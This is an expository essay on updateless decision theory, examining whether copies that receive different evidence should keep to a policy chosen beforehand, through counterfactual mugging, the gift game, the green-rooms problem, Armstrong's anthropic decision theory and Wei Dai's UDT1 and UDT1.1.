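# Updateless commitment and copies with different experiences: whether copies should keep to a policy chosen before they diverged

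## Copies, updating and plans over time: what the question assumes

Updateless commitment means choosing a complete plan from the standpoint one had before some evidence arrived, then carrying it out even where the evidence makes a different act look better. The idea belongs to decision theory, a field shared by philosophy, economics and computer science that studies how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. Much of the debate has taken place on the internet forum LessWrong since 2009, but economists and philosophers had already been writing for decades about plans and people's failure to keep them. The question is most acute for copies, which are agents that started with the same decision procedure, beliefs and values and then received different inputs.

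Suppose a machine copies an agent overnight. One copy wakes in a red room and the other in a green room, and they cannot communicate. Only the red room has a lever. If the copy there pulls it, that copy loses $100 and the other gains $300. Each copy wants money only for itself.

The evening before, the agent knew the whole arrangement except which room it would wake up in. Planning to pull the lever if it woke to red walls gave it an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $300, an average gain of $100, so it planned to pull. One copy then wakes to red walls. It now knows that pulling will cost it $100 and that the $300 will go to someone else. Should it pull anyway, because that was the best plan before the copies separated, or should it do what looks best given what it has since seen?

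### Priors, policies and two ways of ranking acts

An agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it holds before the evidence arrives. On the evening before the copying, the agent's prior was one half for waking to red and one half for waking to green. These probabilities are slightly odd, since both rooms will certainly be occupied, and philosophers disagree about how to assign them. Stuart Armstrong, in *Anthropic Decision Theory*, sets that dispute aside on the ground that settling it would still not tell copies how to act.

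*Updating* replaces the prior with probabilities conditional on what the agent has observed. Under the usual rule, conditionalisation, an agent that becomes certain of something sets its new degrees of belief equal to its old ones conditional on that thing, as Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*. A copy that sees red walls raises its probability that the walls are red from one half to one. In the debate over copies, "updating" also covers choosing by the new probabilities, and the disagreement is almost entirely about that step. An updateless agent in the red room knows the walls are red, but it uses the colour to look up what its policy prescribes.

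A *policy* is a complete rule that assigns an action to every input the agent might receive, such as "on red, pull; on green, wait". An agent committed to a policy can still respond to evidence, because the policy can assign different actions to different inputs. An *updateless* agent picks the policy that is best according to its prior, then takes the action that policy assigns to the input it receives. Wei Dai first turned this procedure into an algorithm. An *updateful* agent picks the action that is best according to its updated probabilities. A *branch* is one of the ways things could have gone according to the prior. Unlike the updateful agent, the updateless agent still gives weight to branches that the evidence has ruled out.

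Decision theorists divide into two main camps on how to score an act or a policy. *Causal decision theory* (CDT) ranks acts by what they cause. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) ranks them by what one would expect on learning that one had chosen them. *The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory*, a recent LessWrong essay, uses the standard example of a lesion that causes both smoking and cancer, in a world where smoking itself does no harm. A follower of CDT sees no reason to abstain, because smoking does not cause the lesion. A follower of EDT, on the usual account, abstains because smoking is evidence of having the lesion.

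Identical copies in identical rooms make the same decision, and as *Anthropic Decision Theory* notes, causal and evidential decision theory also differ on whether an agent can make use of that fact. But under both theories, the copy in the red room should leave the lever alone once it has updated, because pulling the lever would cause it to lose $100, and learning that it had pulled the lever would also be evidence of a $100 loss.

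### Counterfactual mugging

The best-known case of this kind has no copying machine in it. Vladimir Nesov described it in March 2009 in a short post, *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, the forum's customary name for a being that predicts people's choices without error and never lies, appears and says that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed heads, and because it landed heads Omega asks the agent for $100, offering nothing in return. Had the coin landed tails, Omega explains, it would have handed over $10,000, but only if the agent was one that would pay the $100 on heads. (Nesov has the request come on tails and the prize on heads. Nothing hangs on which face is which.)

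By the prior, the policy of paying is worth

½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = +$4,950.

The policy of refusing is worth $0, since Omega gives no prize on tails to someone who would refuse on heads. But once the agent knows the coin landed heads, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. Under CDT and EDT in their usual, updateful form, the agent should therefore refuse, for the same reasons as in the red room.

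Nesov designed the problem to rule out the usual reasons for paying. The agent hears of the game only after the toss, so it could not have committed to paying beforehand. It will never meet Omega again, so a reputation for paying has no value. On the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, a truly random coin might land both ways in different worlds, and the agent could then reason that some real counterpart was collecting the prize. In a postscript, Nesov therefore makes the coin deterministic, so that it lands the same way in practically every world. The benefit then only ever existed as a possibility, and Nesov asks readers whether giving up $100 for it is "an example of winning".

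An early comment on *Counterfactual Mugging* describes No-mega, a being that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent's prior gives probability *p* to meeting No-mega and 1 − *p* to meeting Omega, then paying is the better policy only if $4,950 × (1 − *p*) exceeds $10,000 × *p*, which requires *p* to be below about 0.33. Using the $4,950 figure to justify paying therefore assumes a prior in which offers like No-mega's do not outweigh Omega's. Most readers will grant this for the sake of the example, but it is a bigger assumption to make about an agent that intends to act on its prior in general.

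The case is also an exception to the usual rule that an agent loses nothing by looking at free evidence before choosing. I. J. Good proved in 1967, as Steele and Stefánsson recount in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that an agent who maximises expected utility will always seek free evidence that may bear on its decision. If the agent has to give Omega a binding answer before seeing the coin, it agrees to pay and can expect $4,950. If it can look at the coin first for free, it will refuse to pay on heads. Omega foresees the refusal, and the expectation drops to zero. Good's proof does not cover cases where someone sets the payoffs by predicting how the agent will respond to the evidence.

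### Dynamic inconsistency

Decision theorists call what happens to the agent on heads *dynamic inconsistency*, a conflict between an agent's later preferences over its acts and the plan it earlier judged best, though its goals have not changed. Someone who plans a picnic but stays in because of rain is not dynamically inconsistent, since they are following the fuller plan "go if it is dry, stay in if it is wet", which they would have endorsed the day before. The agent facing Omega, however, no longer prefers to do what its plan specified for heads.

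Many familiar examples of abandoned plans involve impatience rather than new information. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), Chrisoula Andreou describes a saver who always intends to put money aside for retirement but, at each chance to do so, prefers to spend it on one more small indulgence. The saver discounts the future, and so comes to prefer a small treat now to a larger good much later. One can reasonably blame the saver's impatience for that. The agent facing Omega is harder to fault, because it values a dollar exactly as much after the toss as before and has changed only by gaining more accurate information.

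### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

A chooser can handle a conflict between present plans and later preferences in three standard ways. Steele and Stefánsson introduce them through Ulysses, who would like to hear the sirens and still sail home, but knows that their song will make him want to stay. A *naive* chooser picks whichever path looks best at the outset and assumes it will stick to that path. A naive Ulysses sails unrestrained and never leaves the island. A *sophisticated* chooser first predicts what it will choose later, then picks the best path among those it will really follow. A sophisticated Ulysses therefore has the crew tie him to the mast. This idea goes back to the economist Robert Strotz. A *resolute* chooser, whom the philosopher Edward McClennen defended, keeps to the plan it judged best at the start, even if another act looks better when the time comes.

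Real people seem to favour the naive and resolute approaches. In *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, Hey and Lotito ran an experiment that recorded both people's decisions and their evaluations. They found that most subjects took one of these two approaches, with the naive one slightly more common, and that very few were sophisticated.

We can compare how each type would fare against Omega if we relax one of Nesov's conditions and let the agent hear about the game a day before the toss. Nesov also describes how such an agent could bind itself, by signing a contract with a third party under which it forfeits $1,000 if it refuses Omega's request. Refusing on heads would then cost $1,000 and paying would cost $100, so even an agent that updates fully would pay.

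| Chooser | Plan before the toss | Act on heads | Expected result before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Pay | Refuse | $0, though it expects $4,950 |
| Sophisticated, no contract available | Refuse | Refuse | $0 |
| Sophisticated, contract available | Sign, then pay | Pay | $4,950 less the price of the contract |
| Resolute | Pay | Pay | $4,950 |

Academic and forum writers describe the two sophisticated rows differently. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the most popular academic definition of dynamic consistency: if an agent can rationally choose a plan at the start, it can rationally choose the rest of that plan at any later point, once it has carried out the earlier parts. A sophisticated chooser without a contract meets this condition if we count only the plans it expects to carry out. Paying on heads was never one of those plans, so the chooser plans to refuse and then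 does. Schwarz also discusses a stricter version in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, which counts every possible plan and requires that the agent could rationally carry out the best of them. No updateful agent facing Omega meets this stricter version.

Even an agent that meets the milder definition, and does exactly what it planned, can wish it had been able to plan something else. Before the toss, the sophisticated chooser would give any sum up to $4,950 for a contract that forced it to pay. Forum writers often call this "dynamic instability", meaning that the agent does better by its own standards if it can bind itself than if it has to rely on its later choices. Whether the wish for a different plan reveals a fault is disputed. In *Against dynamic consistency*, Anthony DiGiovanni argues that it does not, because the earlier and later selves are separate decision-makers with different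 evidence.

With resolute choice, an agent gets the full $4,950 without paying for a contract, but Steele and Stefánsson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, question what it could mean for an agent to choose against its own preferences for the sake of an earlier plan. If the agent values keeping its commitments, they argue, that belongs in the description of the outcomes, and paying no longer goes against its preferences. They suspect that defenders of resolute choice have a different problem in mind, in which the later "choice" is not really open.

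*The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory* distinguishes updateless agents from resolute ones, though the two act alike in many problems. Resoluteness is about how an agent treats an earlier plan, while updatelessness is about the standpoint from which it selects a policy. In Nesov's original version of counterfactual mugging, the agent learns of the game only after the coin toss, so it has no earlier plan to keep. A strictly resolute agent therefore has no reason to pay, but an updateless agent works out which policy it would have chosen by its prior, and pays. Copies will often be in the same position, because before they separated they had not thought about the choice that one of them now faces.

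### The heads self and the tails self as copies

Omega has to know what the agent would do on heads to decide whether to hand over the prize on tails. One way to find out is to run the agent's decision procedure with "heads" as its input. The same procedure then handles two inputs, so one can describe the agent as two selves. They share a prior, values and a way of deciding, but they have seen different things and cannot talk, and what the heads self does determines what the tails self receives. The same description fits the copies in the red and green rooms. In both cases, one party gives up $100 so that the other gains more, under a plan that looked good to the single agent they both came from.

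The same move appears outside thought experiments about Omega. Strotz's sophisticated planner must treat its later self as someone whose choices it can predict but not dictate. As Siniscalchi (2010) observes in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, economists typically interpret such planning as a game played by "multiple selves" of one individual. Abram Demski goes further in *Coherent Care*, where a decision problem may call on the same decision procedure at several points, and an agent is centrally a collection of related decisions with some continuity of purpose between them.

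The two cases differ in that both rooms are occupied, whereas once the coin has landed heads, no tails self exists, as Nesov makes clear in his postscript about the deterministic coin. This doesn't change the arithmetic for copies that care only about their own money, but it matters a good deal for copies that care about each other. A copy in the red room that values its twin's dollars as highly as its own can update fully on seeing the walls and still find that pulling the lever yields a net gain of $200. The heads self may care about the tails self just as much, but after updating it gives the tails branch a probability of zero, so it counts nobody as receiving the $10,000, and the expected value of paying is still −$100.

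## How different evidence sets copies against the plan they shared

The unselfish copy in the red room still wants to pull the lever after seeing the walls. More generally, when the copies all exist, care about the same total and update correctly, no single copy can improve on the best shared policy by departing from it while the others follow it.

### When separation does no harm

A game is *common-payoff* if every player always receives the same payoff. The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, who studied such games under the name of team theory, pointed out in 1972 that the combination of strategies with the highest payoff is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no player gains by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) calls this point obvious. If one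 player did gain, everyone would gain, and the combination could not have been the best.

A strategy in this sense can be a whole policy, so the argument covers copies that see different things. A policy's value is an average over everything a copy might observe, weighted by probability. Suppose a copy sees green walls and finds, after updating, that some other act would do more for the total than the one the policy prescribes. Then a policy that prescribed that other act for that copy when it sees green would have had a higher average from the start, so the original policy was not the best one.

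McLennan (1998) applied the same property to elections in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*. Condorcet's theorem concerns voters who want the same outcome but hold different information, and under its conditions a vote does better on average than any one voter choosing alone. "Naive" versions of the theorem assume that people vote for whatever their own information favours. McLennan showed that whenever a naive version holds, a strategic version holds too, because the best combination of voting strategies does at least as well as naive voting and is an equilibrium.

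Copies run the same procedure, so they cannot choose different strategies unless something tells them apart. Emmons and colleagues illustrate this with two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis serve both groups and 1 if they drive to the same place. Identical taxis do best by each tossing a coin, for an average of 1.5. This is an equilibrium, because if one taxi tosses a coin, the other can expect 1.5 whatever it does. Emmons and colleagues prove that a shared strategy is always an equilibrium if no small shared change would improve it. Different evidence would help the taxis. If one saw a red light and the other a green one, the policy "home on red, work on green" would give them a payoff of 2.

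The guarantee holds for the best policy but may not hold for one that is merely good. Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, describes a sleeper whom experimenters wake three times, erasing her memory in between, which puts her in much the same position as three copies that cannot communicate. Each time, she presses Left or Right. She gets $200 in total if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if twice and $100 if three times. Suppose she is sure that her other two presses match each other. Pressing Right now then seems to gain her $100 whether those presses are Left or Right, so she presses it every time and ends up with $100 instead of the $200 she would get by always pressing Left.

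Always pressing Left is not an equilibrium, because pressing Right once does better. If she can randomise, the best policy is to press Right about 15% of the time, which is worth about $221 on average. At that rate both buttons do equally well, so she is no longer tempted to deviate.

### The gift game

The problem is harder to remove when each copy cares only about its own payoff. In a small game made up for illustration, each of two copies can give the other a gift worth 2 to the recipient. Giving lowers the giver's payoff by 1 or 3, with equal chance and independently of the amount for the other copy. Both copies see how much giving would take from each of them, then choose whether to give without communicating.

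Here is what the two copies receive under three ways of choosing, with the first copy's payoff given first:

| Costs | Give only when own cost is 1 | Give only when both costs are 1 | Never give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | +1, +1 | +1, +1 | 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | −1, +2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 3 and 1 | +2, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 3 and 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Average for each copy | +0.5 | +0.25 | 0 |

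Before the copies learn their costs, the best policy they could share is "give only when my cost is 1." Under it, a copy pays 1 half the time and receives 2 half the time, for an average gain of 0.5. Because the recipient gets 2, giving adds value overall when it costs 1 and loses value when it costs 3.

Copies that treat each other's choices as independent never give, because giving only makes the giver worse off. Copies that rely on correlation do a little better. When both costs are 1, the copies face identical situations, so each can reason that if it gives, the other will too, for a net gain of 1 each. When both costs are 3, the same reasoning leads them not to give. But a copy that counts on correlation only between identical situations has no reason to give when one cost is 1 and the other is 3.

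Those unequal costs are the hard case, and they account for half of the policy's value. Under the policy, the copy with the cost of 1 gives and the other copy does not, so the first copy gets nothing back. A stronger belief that their choices are correlated would not change this. The first copy knows both costs and what the other copy will do, and it is right that giving will leave it 1 worse off.

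The best policy uses evidence too, since it decides who should give based on each copy's cost. A copy that ignored its costs and always gave would average 0, the same as one that never gave. The conflict arises because a selfish copy also uses the costs to work out which of the two copies it is.

Fairly modest concern for the other copy is enough to remove the conflict. A copy that would lose 1 unit by giving will still want to give after learning what each would lose, if it values each unit its twin receives at more than half a unit of its own. A copy that would lose 3 units will refuse unless it values its twin's units at more than one and a half times its own. Between these two values, the choice each copy makes after updating matches the policy exactly.

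### The green and red rooms

Copies can turn against their plan without any selfishness at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, posed a case there in 2009 with twenty copies that all care about the same total. If a coin lands heads, 18 of them wake in green rooms and 2 in red. If it lands tails, 2 wake in green rooms and 18 in red. An experimenter then asks every copy in a green room whether to pay $1 to each green-room copy and take $3 from each red-room copy, and does so only if they all agree. (Yudkowsky used an unknown binary digit of pi in place of the coin.)

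Accepting yields $18 − $6 = $12 on heads and $2 − $54 = −$52 on tails. Before anyone wakes, the policy of accepting on green is therefore worth

½ × $12 + ½ × (−$52) = −$20.

A copy then wakes and sees green. Green is nine times as likely on heads as on tails, so it now gives heads a probability of 90%, and accepting appears to be worth

0.9 × $12 + 0.1 × (−$52) = +$5.60.

Everyone wanted to refuse the deal beforehand, but now every copy in a green room wants to accept it. All twenty copies exist whichever way the coin fell, and seeing green has not ruled out either result. The same conflict arises if the copies care about paperclips instead of one another. For example, a deal that makes one paperclip on heads and destroys three on tails has an expected value of −1 paperclip beforehand, but +0.6 for a copy that sees green.

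The +$5.60 comes from counting one joint decision many times over. On heads there are 18 green-room copies, and each credits itself with the whole $12. On tails there are only 2 to charge themselves with the −$52. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that each copy should count only its share of the responsibility. On heads that is $12 ÷ 18, or about $0.67, and on tails it is −$52 ÷ 2 = −$26. The copy that sees green then gets

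0.9 × $0.67 + 0.1 × (−$26) = $0.60 − $2.60 = −$2,

and it refuses. The coin toss puts 10 copies in green rooms on average, and 10 × −$2 gives back the original −$20. This will work for any numbers of rooms and any payoffs. Updating multiplies the weight of each outcome by the number of copies that would see green, and sharing divides the payoff by the same number.

The puzzle also arises without copying. A LessWrong commenter called Psy-Kosh recast it with ordinary people. In one later version, ten people want money to go to the same charity, and a coin toss makes nine of them "deciders" on tails but only one on heads. If the deciders all vote yea, the charity gets $1,000 on tails and $100 on heads. If they all vote nay, it gets $700 either way. Before the toss, yea has an expected value of $550, so the group should plan on nay. But a person who learns that they are a decider thinks tails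 is 90% likely, which raises the expected value of yea to $910.

*Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem*, a LessWrong discussion, explains what is wrong with the $910 figure. Nine of the ten people will guess the coin correctly from whether they are deciders, but half the time the one who guesses wrongly is the sole decider. So although each person has a 90% chance of being right about the coin, the chance of the larger donation is never more than 50%.

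### Where the double count comes from

Causal and evidential reasoners can both arrive at +$5.60, but they reason differently. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) describes the difference for a player who cannot tell several moments of choice apart. A causal reasoner assumes it can change what it does now while its behaviour at the other moments stays the same, whereas an evidential reasoner assumes that a change now means the same change at all of them.

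An evidential copy in a green room assumes that if it says yes, every green-room copy does too, so it counts the combined effect of all their answers. It then weights that effect by the 90% probability of heads, which already reflects how many more copies see green after heads than after tails.

A causal copy that expects the others to accept also counts the full effect, and with better reason, because its refusal alone would cancel the deal. Universal acceptance is a Nash equilibrium, even though it is worth −$20. If one copy switched to refusing on green, the average would fall to −$22.80, because that copy is usually in a green room when the deal is good and seldom in one when it is bad. Universal refusal is also an equilibrium, and at $0 it is the best available. The common-payoff result still holds, but copies can get stuck on a bad policy when each expects the others to follow it.

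So Bostrom's division is better seen as a correction that makes the updated figures agree with the plan again. It is hard to read as a description of what one copy's answer causes.

In an *additive* game, each choice adds a separate amount to the total and has no other effect. Conitzer proves that a causal reasoner in such a game will always do what was best beforehand, provided the reasoner weights each possibility by the number of times someone would be awake with the same evidence. The number of copies then enters the calculation only once, through the probabilities, and each copy counts only what its own act contributes. The green and red rooms are not additive, because one refusal cancels the effect of everyone else's consent.

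An evidential reasoner with the same probabilities can go wrong even in additive games. Conitzer's example uses the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which Beauty wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and never remembers an earlier waking. At each waking she presses Left, which pays 5 on heads, or Right, which pays 2 on tails. Before she sleeps, a policy of pressing Left is worth ½ × 5 = 2.5 and a policy of pressing Right is worth ½ × 4 = 2. On waking, she counts three possible wakings and gives tails a probability of two thirds. If she also assumes that pressing Right now means pressing it at both wakings, she values Right at ⅔ × 4, or about 2.67, and Left at only ⅓ × 5, or about 1.67. A causal Beauty with the same beliefs would count only the current press, value Right at about 1.33, and correctly choose Left.

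Another of Conitzer's examples is closer to the case of copies with different experiences. A three-sided coin can land heads, tails or on its edge, with equal chance. Beauty wakes once with one set of experiences on heads, and once with a different set on tails. If the coin lands on its edge, she wakes twice, once with each set. Choosing Left pays 3 if the coin landed heads or tails, and choosing Right pays 2 per waking if it landed on its edge. Before the toss, always choosing Left has an expected payoff of 2, compared with about 1.33 for always choosing Right.

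Suppose she now wakes with the first set of experiences. That rules out tails and leaves heads and edge equally likely. The two kinds of waking are symmetrical, so an evidential Beauty expects to make the same choice in both. She values Left at ½ × 3 = 1.5 and Right at ½ × 4 = 2, and chooses Right. She has only conditioned on what she saw. But she counts the edge payoff once when she has the first experience and again when she has the second, so it gets twice the weight it had in the plan.

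One response is to stop evidential reasoners from updating in this way. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a LessWrong essay, objects that a rule for forming beliefs needs to be judged on epistemic grounds, so a bad fit with evidential decision theory is not in itself a reason to think the green-room copy is wrong to be 90% confident of heads. That seems right about belief, but it leaves open whether the copy should use the 90% in this calculation, and the −$20 is a strong reason not to.

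### Anthropic decision theory

Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, a version of updateless decision theory for problems about which observer one is, does not use the disputed probabilities. Its agents use only the probability an outside observer would assign to each possible world, their own values, and the ways their decisions depend on each other (Armstrong 2017, *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*). In the green room, such an agent keeps the coin's probability at one half, recognises that the green-room copies will all accept or all refuse, and calculates that accepting has an expected value of −$20.

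Armstrong's main example shows how much then turns on what copies care about. Each time Beauty wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she cares about the total across all wakings, a coupon at price *x* is worth

½ × 2(1 − *x*) + ½ × (−*x*) = 1 − 1.5*x*,

so she should buy at any price below £⅔. If she cares about the average across her wakings instead, it is worth ½ × (1 − *x*) + ½ × (−*x*) = ½ − *x*, and she should stop at £½. These are the prices one would expect from people who gave tails a probability of two thirds and one half, but here both buyers agree that the coin is fair.

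Selfish copies are harder to classify, because "selfish" can mean more than one thing. A copy might care only about one particular body and place no value on a world in which someone else wakes in its place. Armstrong finds that such a copy pays up to £⅔. A copy might instead care about whichever single copy wakes on heads, because that copy is psychologically just like it, but still ignore its twin on tails. A copy that is selfish in this second sense pays at most £½.

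To justify acting on the earlier plan, Armstrong starts from the principle that an agent can commit its later self to a decision, unless the later self will have forgotten the commitment or will have different preferences. Selfish copies have different preferences even when they are identical, because each wants money for itself. Values like these, which refer to the one who holds them, are *indexical*. Similarly, two nationalists who both believe in "my country, right or wrong" can want opposite things if they live in different countries.

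For selfish copies, Armstrong therefore needs a further principle, that agents should decide the same way in two situations if both offer the same possible joint decisions with the same payoff to each agent. A causal decision theorist can object that talk of joint decisions already assumes evidential reasoning. Armstrong answers that selfish agents could see the principle as a deal that each would want all of them to follow. This is weaker support than the principle about commitment has, and Armstrong presents the principles from most to least intuitive.

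The theory covers agents that are not identical by using what Armstrong calls a *self-confirming linking*. A linking is any restriction on which combinations of decisions two agents could reach, such as "we will both decide the same way". It is self-confirming if, when both agents believe it, they reach decisions that make it true. An anthropic decision theorist adopts such a linking with any agent that would do the same, then picks the act with the highest expected utility given the linking.

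Armstrong considers two copies that share a cause, each with an even chance of valuing a coupon at 5 pence more than its face value, perhaps because it likes the colour. At prices below £⅔ both will buy, and above about £0.72 neither will, so if both assume they will decide alike, they do. At prices in between, a copy that likes the colour would buy if it assumed the other would do the same, but a copy that doesn't like it would not buy, so the assumption that their decisions are linked can fail. Armstrong does not settle what to do when such a link is only likely to hold, and asks in a footnote whether the agents should decide before or after they learn of their extra valuation.

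That footnote describes the choice in the gift game. Suppose the copies look for a linking after they have seen their costs. If the costs are equal, copies who assume "we both give or neither does" will choose alike, which makes the assumption true. If the costs are 1 and 3, the copy with the lower cost would gain 1 from an exchange of gifts and the other would lose 1, so they would choose differently and the assumption would be false. The copies therefore get the average of +0.25 in the middle column of the table. To get +0.5, they have to choose as they would have before they knew the costs, when both had the same reason to favour the policy.

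Armstrong acknowledges a related gap in the theory. Agents that differ may agree that cooperation is worthwhile but disagree about who should get most of the gains, so they have to negotiate. Without an agreed way to divide the gains, the theory is incomplete for copies whose evidence has given them different stakes.

### Three sources of conflict

The cases so far turn copies against their plan for three different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

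An agent can stop giving weight to branches that its evidence has ruled out. This happens in counterfactual mugging, where caring more about its other self would not make the agent keep to the shared plan, because its evidence tells it that the other self's branch did not occur.

In the gift game, the copies turn against the policy because their values are indexical, meaning that each cares about "what I get". Both copies exist and neither has misjudged the odds, so they would follow the policy again if each cared about "what we get" instead. But even selfish copies endorsed the policy before they saw their costs. Their values set them against it only once the evidence has shown each copy which side of the exchange it is on. Whether copies are entitled to indexical values is a separate dispute.

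In the green and red rooms, the copies count a joint effect once for each copy that helps bring it about. More altruism would not change their answer, because they already care about the same total. More attention to ruled-out branches would not change it either, because both results of the coin are still possible. To avoid this repeated counting, they can divide the effect among themselves or keep weighting it by the prior.

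A comment on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* considers an agent that foresees trouble from updating and from indexical values, but does not want to fix a policy now because its later self will be better at deciding what to do. The commenter concludes that the agent should, if it can, make itself updateless and give up its indexical values. Becoming updateless would also solve the green rooms problem, since each copy would weigh the joint effect of the copies' choices using the coin's original odds.

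## The case for following the policy chosen before the copies diverged

Proponents of the updateless position think a copy can get the benefits of rebuilding itself in advance just by following the policy that is best according to the prior, even if nobody had thought of that policy before the copies diverged.

*Another attempt to explain UDT*, a 2010 LessWrong post, sums up the attitude as "You're all your copies at once." It describes a sleeper who cannot tell whether it is Monday or Tuesday and can act as if it were both. Updateless theorists extend the attitude to copies that can tell themselves apart. On their view, the decision procedure that chooses in the red room also runs in the green room, and its choice on seeing red walls should take account of both rooms.

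### Wei Dai's first version

Wei Dai turned this idea into an algorithm in August 2009, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai now calls that version UDT1, for updateless decision theory.

Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has its own source code, S, and an input, X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and it must return an output, Y. Dai treats the physical universe as a program that calls S as a subroutine. The algorithm affects the world because the program uses whatever S returns.

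UDT1 needs three things before any input arrives: a list of the programs that the universe might be, a utility function over *execution histories* (complete records of how those programs run), and what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that estimates how the programs would run if S returned a given output. If the agent's preferences about one program do not depend on what happens in another, the utility function reduces to a probability for each program and a utility for each way it might run, and the probabilities serve as the prior. Dai does not specify how the "mathematical intuition" subroutine works, because nobody had a settled theory of uncertainty about the results of calculations.

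When an input arrives, UDT1 estimates, for each possible output, how likely every combination of execution histories would be if S returned that output on that input. It multiplies each probability by the utility of the combination, adds up the results for each output, and returns the output with the highest total.

S never deletes the programs that the input has ruled out. It can safely ignore a program whose run does not depend on S's answer, because that program adds the same amount to every option. But a program can depend on S's answer to an input even if the program never gives S that input.

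Counterfactual mugging is such a case. Dai writes it as a program that starts the agent off with $100. On heads, the program calls S with the input "heads" and deducts $100 if S agrees to pay. On tails, it runs Omega's prediction of what S would do on "heads", and adds $10,000 if the prediction is that S would pay. If Omega predicts perfectly, an agent that has just received "heads" compares

pay: ½ × $0 + ½ × $10,100 = $5,050

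refuse: ½ × $100 + ½ × $100 = $100.

The difference is the same $4,950 as before the toss. The tails program still counts because the answer to "heads" changes how that program runs. With these sums, paying is better even if Omega is an imperfect predictor, as long as paying adds more than one percentage point to the chance that Omega predicts payment.

### How the same procedure learns from evidence

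Dai's next example shows that an algorithm can learn even if it never conditions on its input. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. A program draws them one by one without replacement, and before each draw it calls S to get the probability that the next ball will be red. If S returns *p*, the program adds log₂ *p* to the score when the ball is red and log₂(1 − *p*) when it is white. The agent gives equal weight to all 10! (about 3.6 million) orders in which the balls could come out, and its input is the list of colours drawn so far.

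If the first ball is red, UDT1 has to pick a number to return on the input "red". That number affects the score only in the orders that start with a red ball, because in the others S never receives this input. Among the orders that start with red, the second ball is red four times out of nine. So UDT1 looks for the *p* that maximises

4/9 × log₂ *p* + 5/9 × log₂(1 − *p*),

and finds *p* = 4/9. A Bayesian who conditions on the first ball gives the same answer. In a sample run that Dai prints, the first two balls are red, and the ideal predictions go from 1/2 to 4/9 to 3/8. They reach 0 when only white balls are left.

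The orders that start with white keep their full weight throughout, but they drop out of the calculation because nothing the agent says after seeing red can affect them. For a single agent that receives each input at most once, the updateless and updateful approaches therefore recommend the same act whenever the response to an input matters only in the branches where the agent receives that input. Most everyday evidence meets this condition, but Omega's coin does not, because the response to heads mainly affects what happens if the coin lands tails.

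### Two copies with different numbers

In February 2010 Dai found a problem that UDT1 seemed unable to handle. Omega tells an agent that it has just been copied and that the copies are numbered 1 and 2. Each copy learns its own number, then chooses A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different letters and nothing if they choose the same one.

The copies want the same thing, and a good plan, such as "A if my number is 1, B if it is 2", is easy to find. But a copy running UDT1 takes its own number as given and then compares A with B. To compare them, copy 1 needs to know what each answer implies about S's output on input 2.

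A copy might assume that the other copy will give the same answer. Then whichever letter it chooses, the other copy will choose too, and each option is worth $0. It has no reason to prefer either letter, and if the other copy breaks the tie in the same way, their answers will match.

A copy does no better by assuming that the other copy will give the opposite answer. Now A and B are each worth $10, so the copy is again indifferent and has to break the tie somehow, perhaps by choosing the letter that comes first in the alphabet. The other copy reasons the same way about its own number and also chooses A. They get nothing, and their assumption that they would answer differently turns out to be false.

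A copy that is uncertain about the other's choice still faces the same tie. If it thinks the other will differ from it with probability *q*, whichever letter it picks, then both letters are worth $10 × *q*. The copies could tell themselves apart by their numbers, but UDT1 never compares ways of using those numbers.

Dai's correction, UDT1.1, has each copy put its number aside at first and rank the policies:

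| Policy | Copy 1 answers | Copy 2 answers | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on 1, A on 2 | A | A | $0 |
| B on 1, B on 2 | B | B | $0 |
| A on 1, B on 2 | A | B | $10 |
| B on 1, A on 2 | B | A | $10 |

Two policies tie for best. Both copies pick the one that comes first in some fixed order, say the third row. Each copy looks up its own number only after picking the policy. Copy 1 answers A, copy 2 answers B, and each gets $10.

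The copies have to break the tie the same way. If copy 1 followed the third row and copy 2 the fourth, both would answer A and get nothing. If each tossed its own coin to choose between the two rows, they would fail half the time. So the copies must share a tie-breaking rule that doesn't depend on anything only one of them has seen.

McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formulas for both versions. UDT1 receives an input *X* and picks the output *Y* that maximises

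EU(*Y*, given input *X*) = Σ M(*X*, *Y*, *E*) × U(*E*),

where the sum runs over all combinations *E* of execution histories, U(*E*) is the utility of a combination, and M is the probability that the mathematical intuition assigns to it. UDT1.1 picks a whole policy *f*, which maps every input to an output, so as to maximise

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) × U(*E*).

If *f*\* is the best policy, the agent returns *f*\*(*X*). The input does not appear in the second formula. McAllister points out that an agent that remembers *f*\* never needs to calculate another expected utility.

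In effect, *f*\* is a lookup table. In a comment on *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai had already suggested a similar rule, that an agent should do what its creator would want. The agent imagines that its creator had the time and computing power to write a giant table with the best output for every possible input, then returns the entry for the input it has received. Another reader called this "pass the buck" decision theory. For copies, the agent that existed the evening before can serve as the creator.

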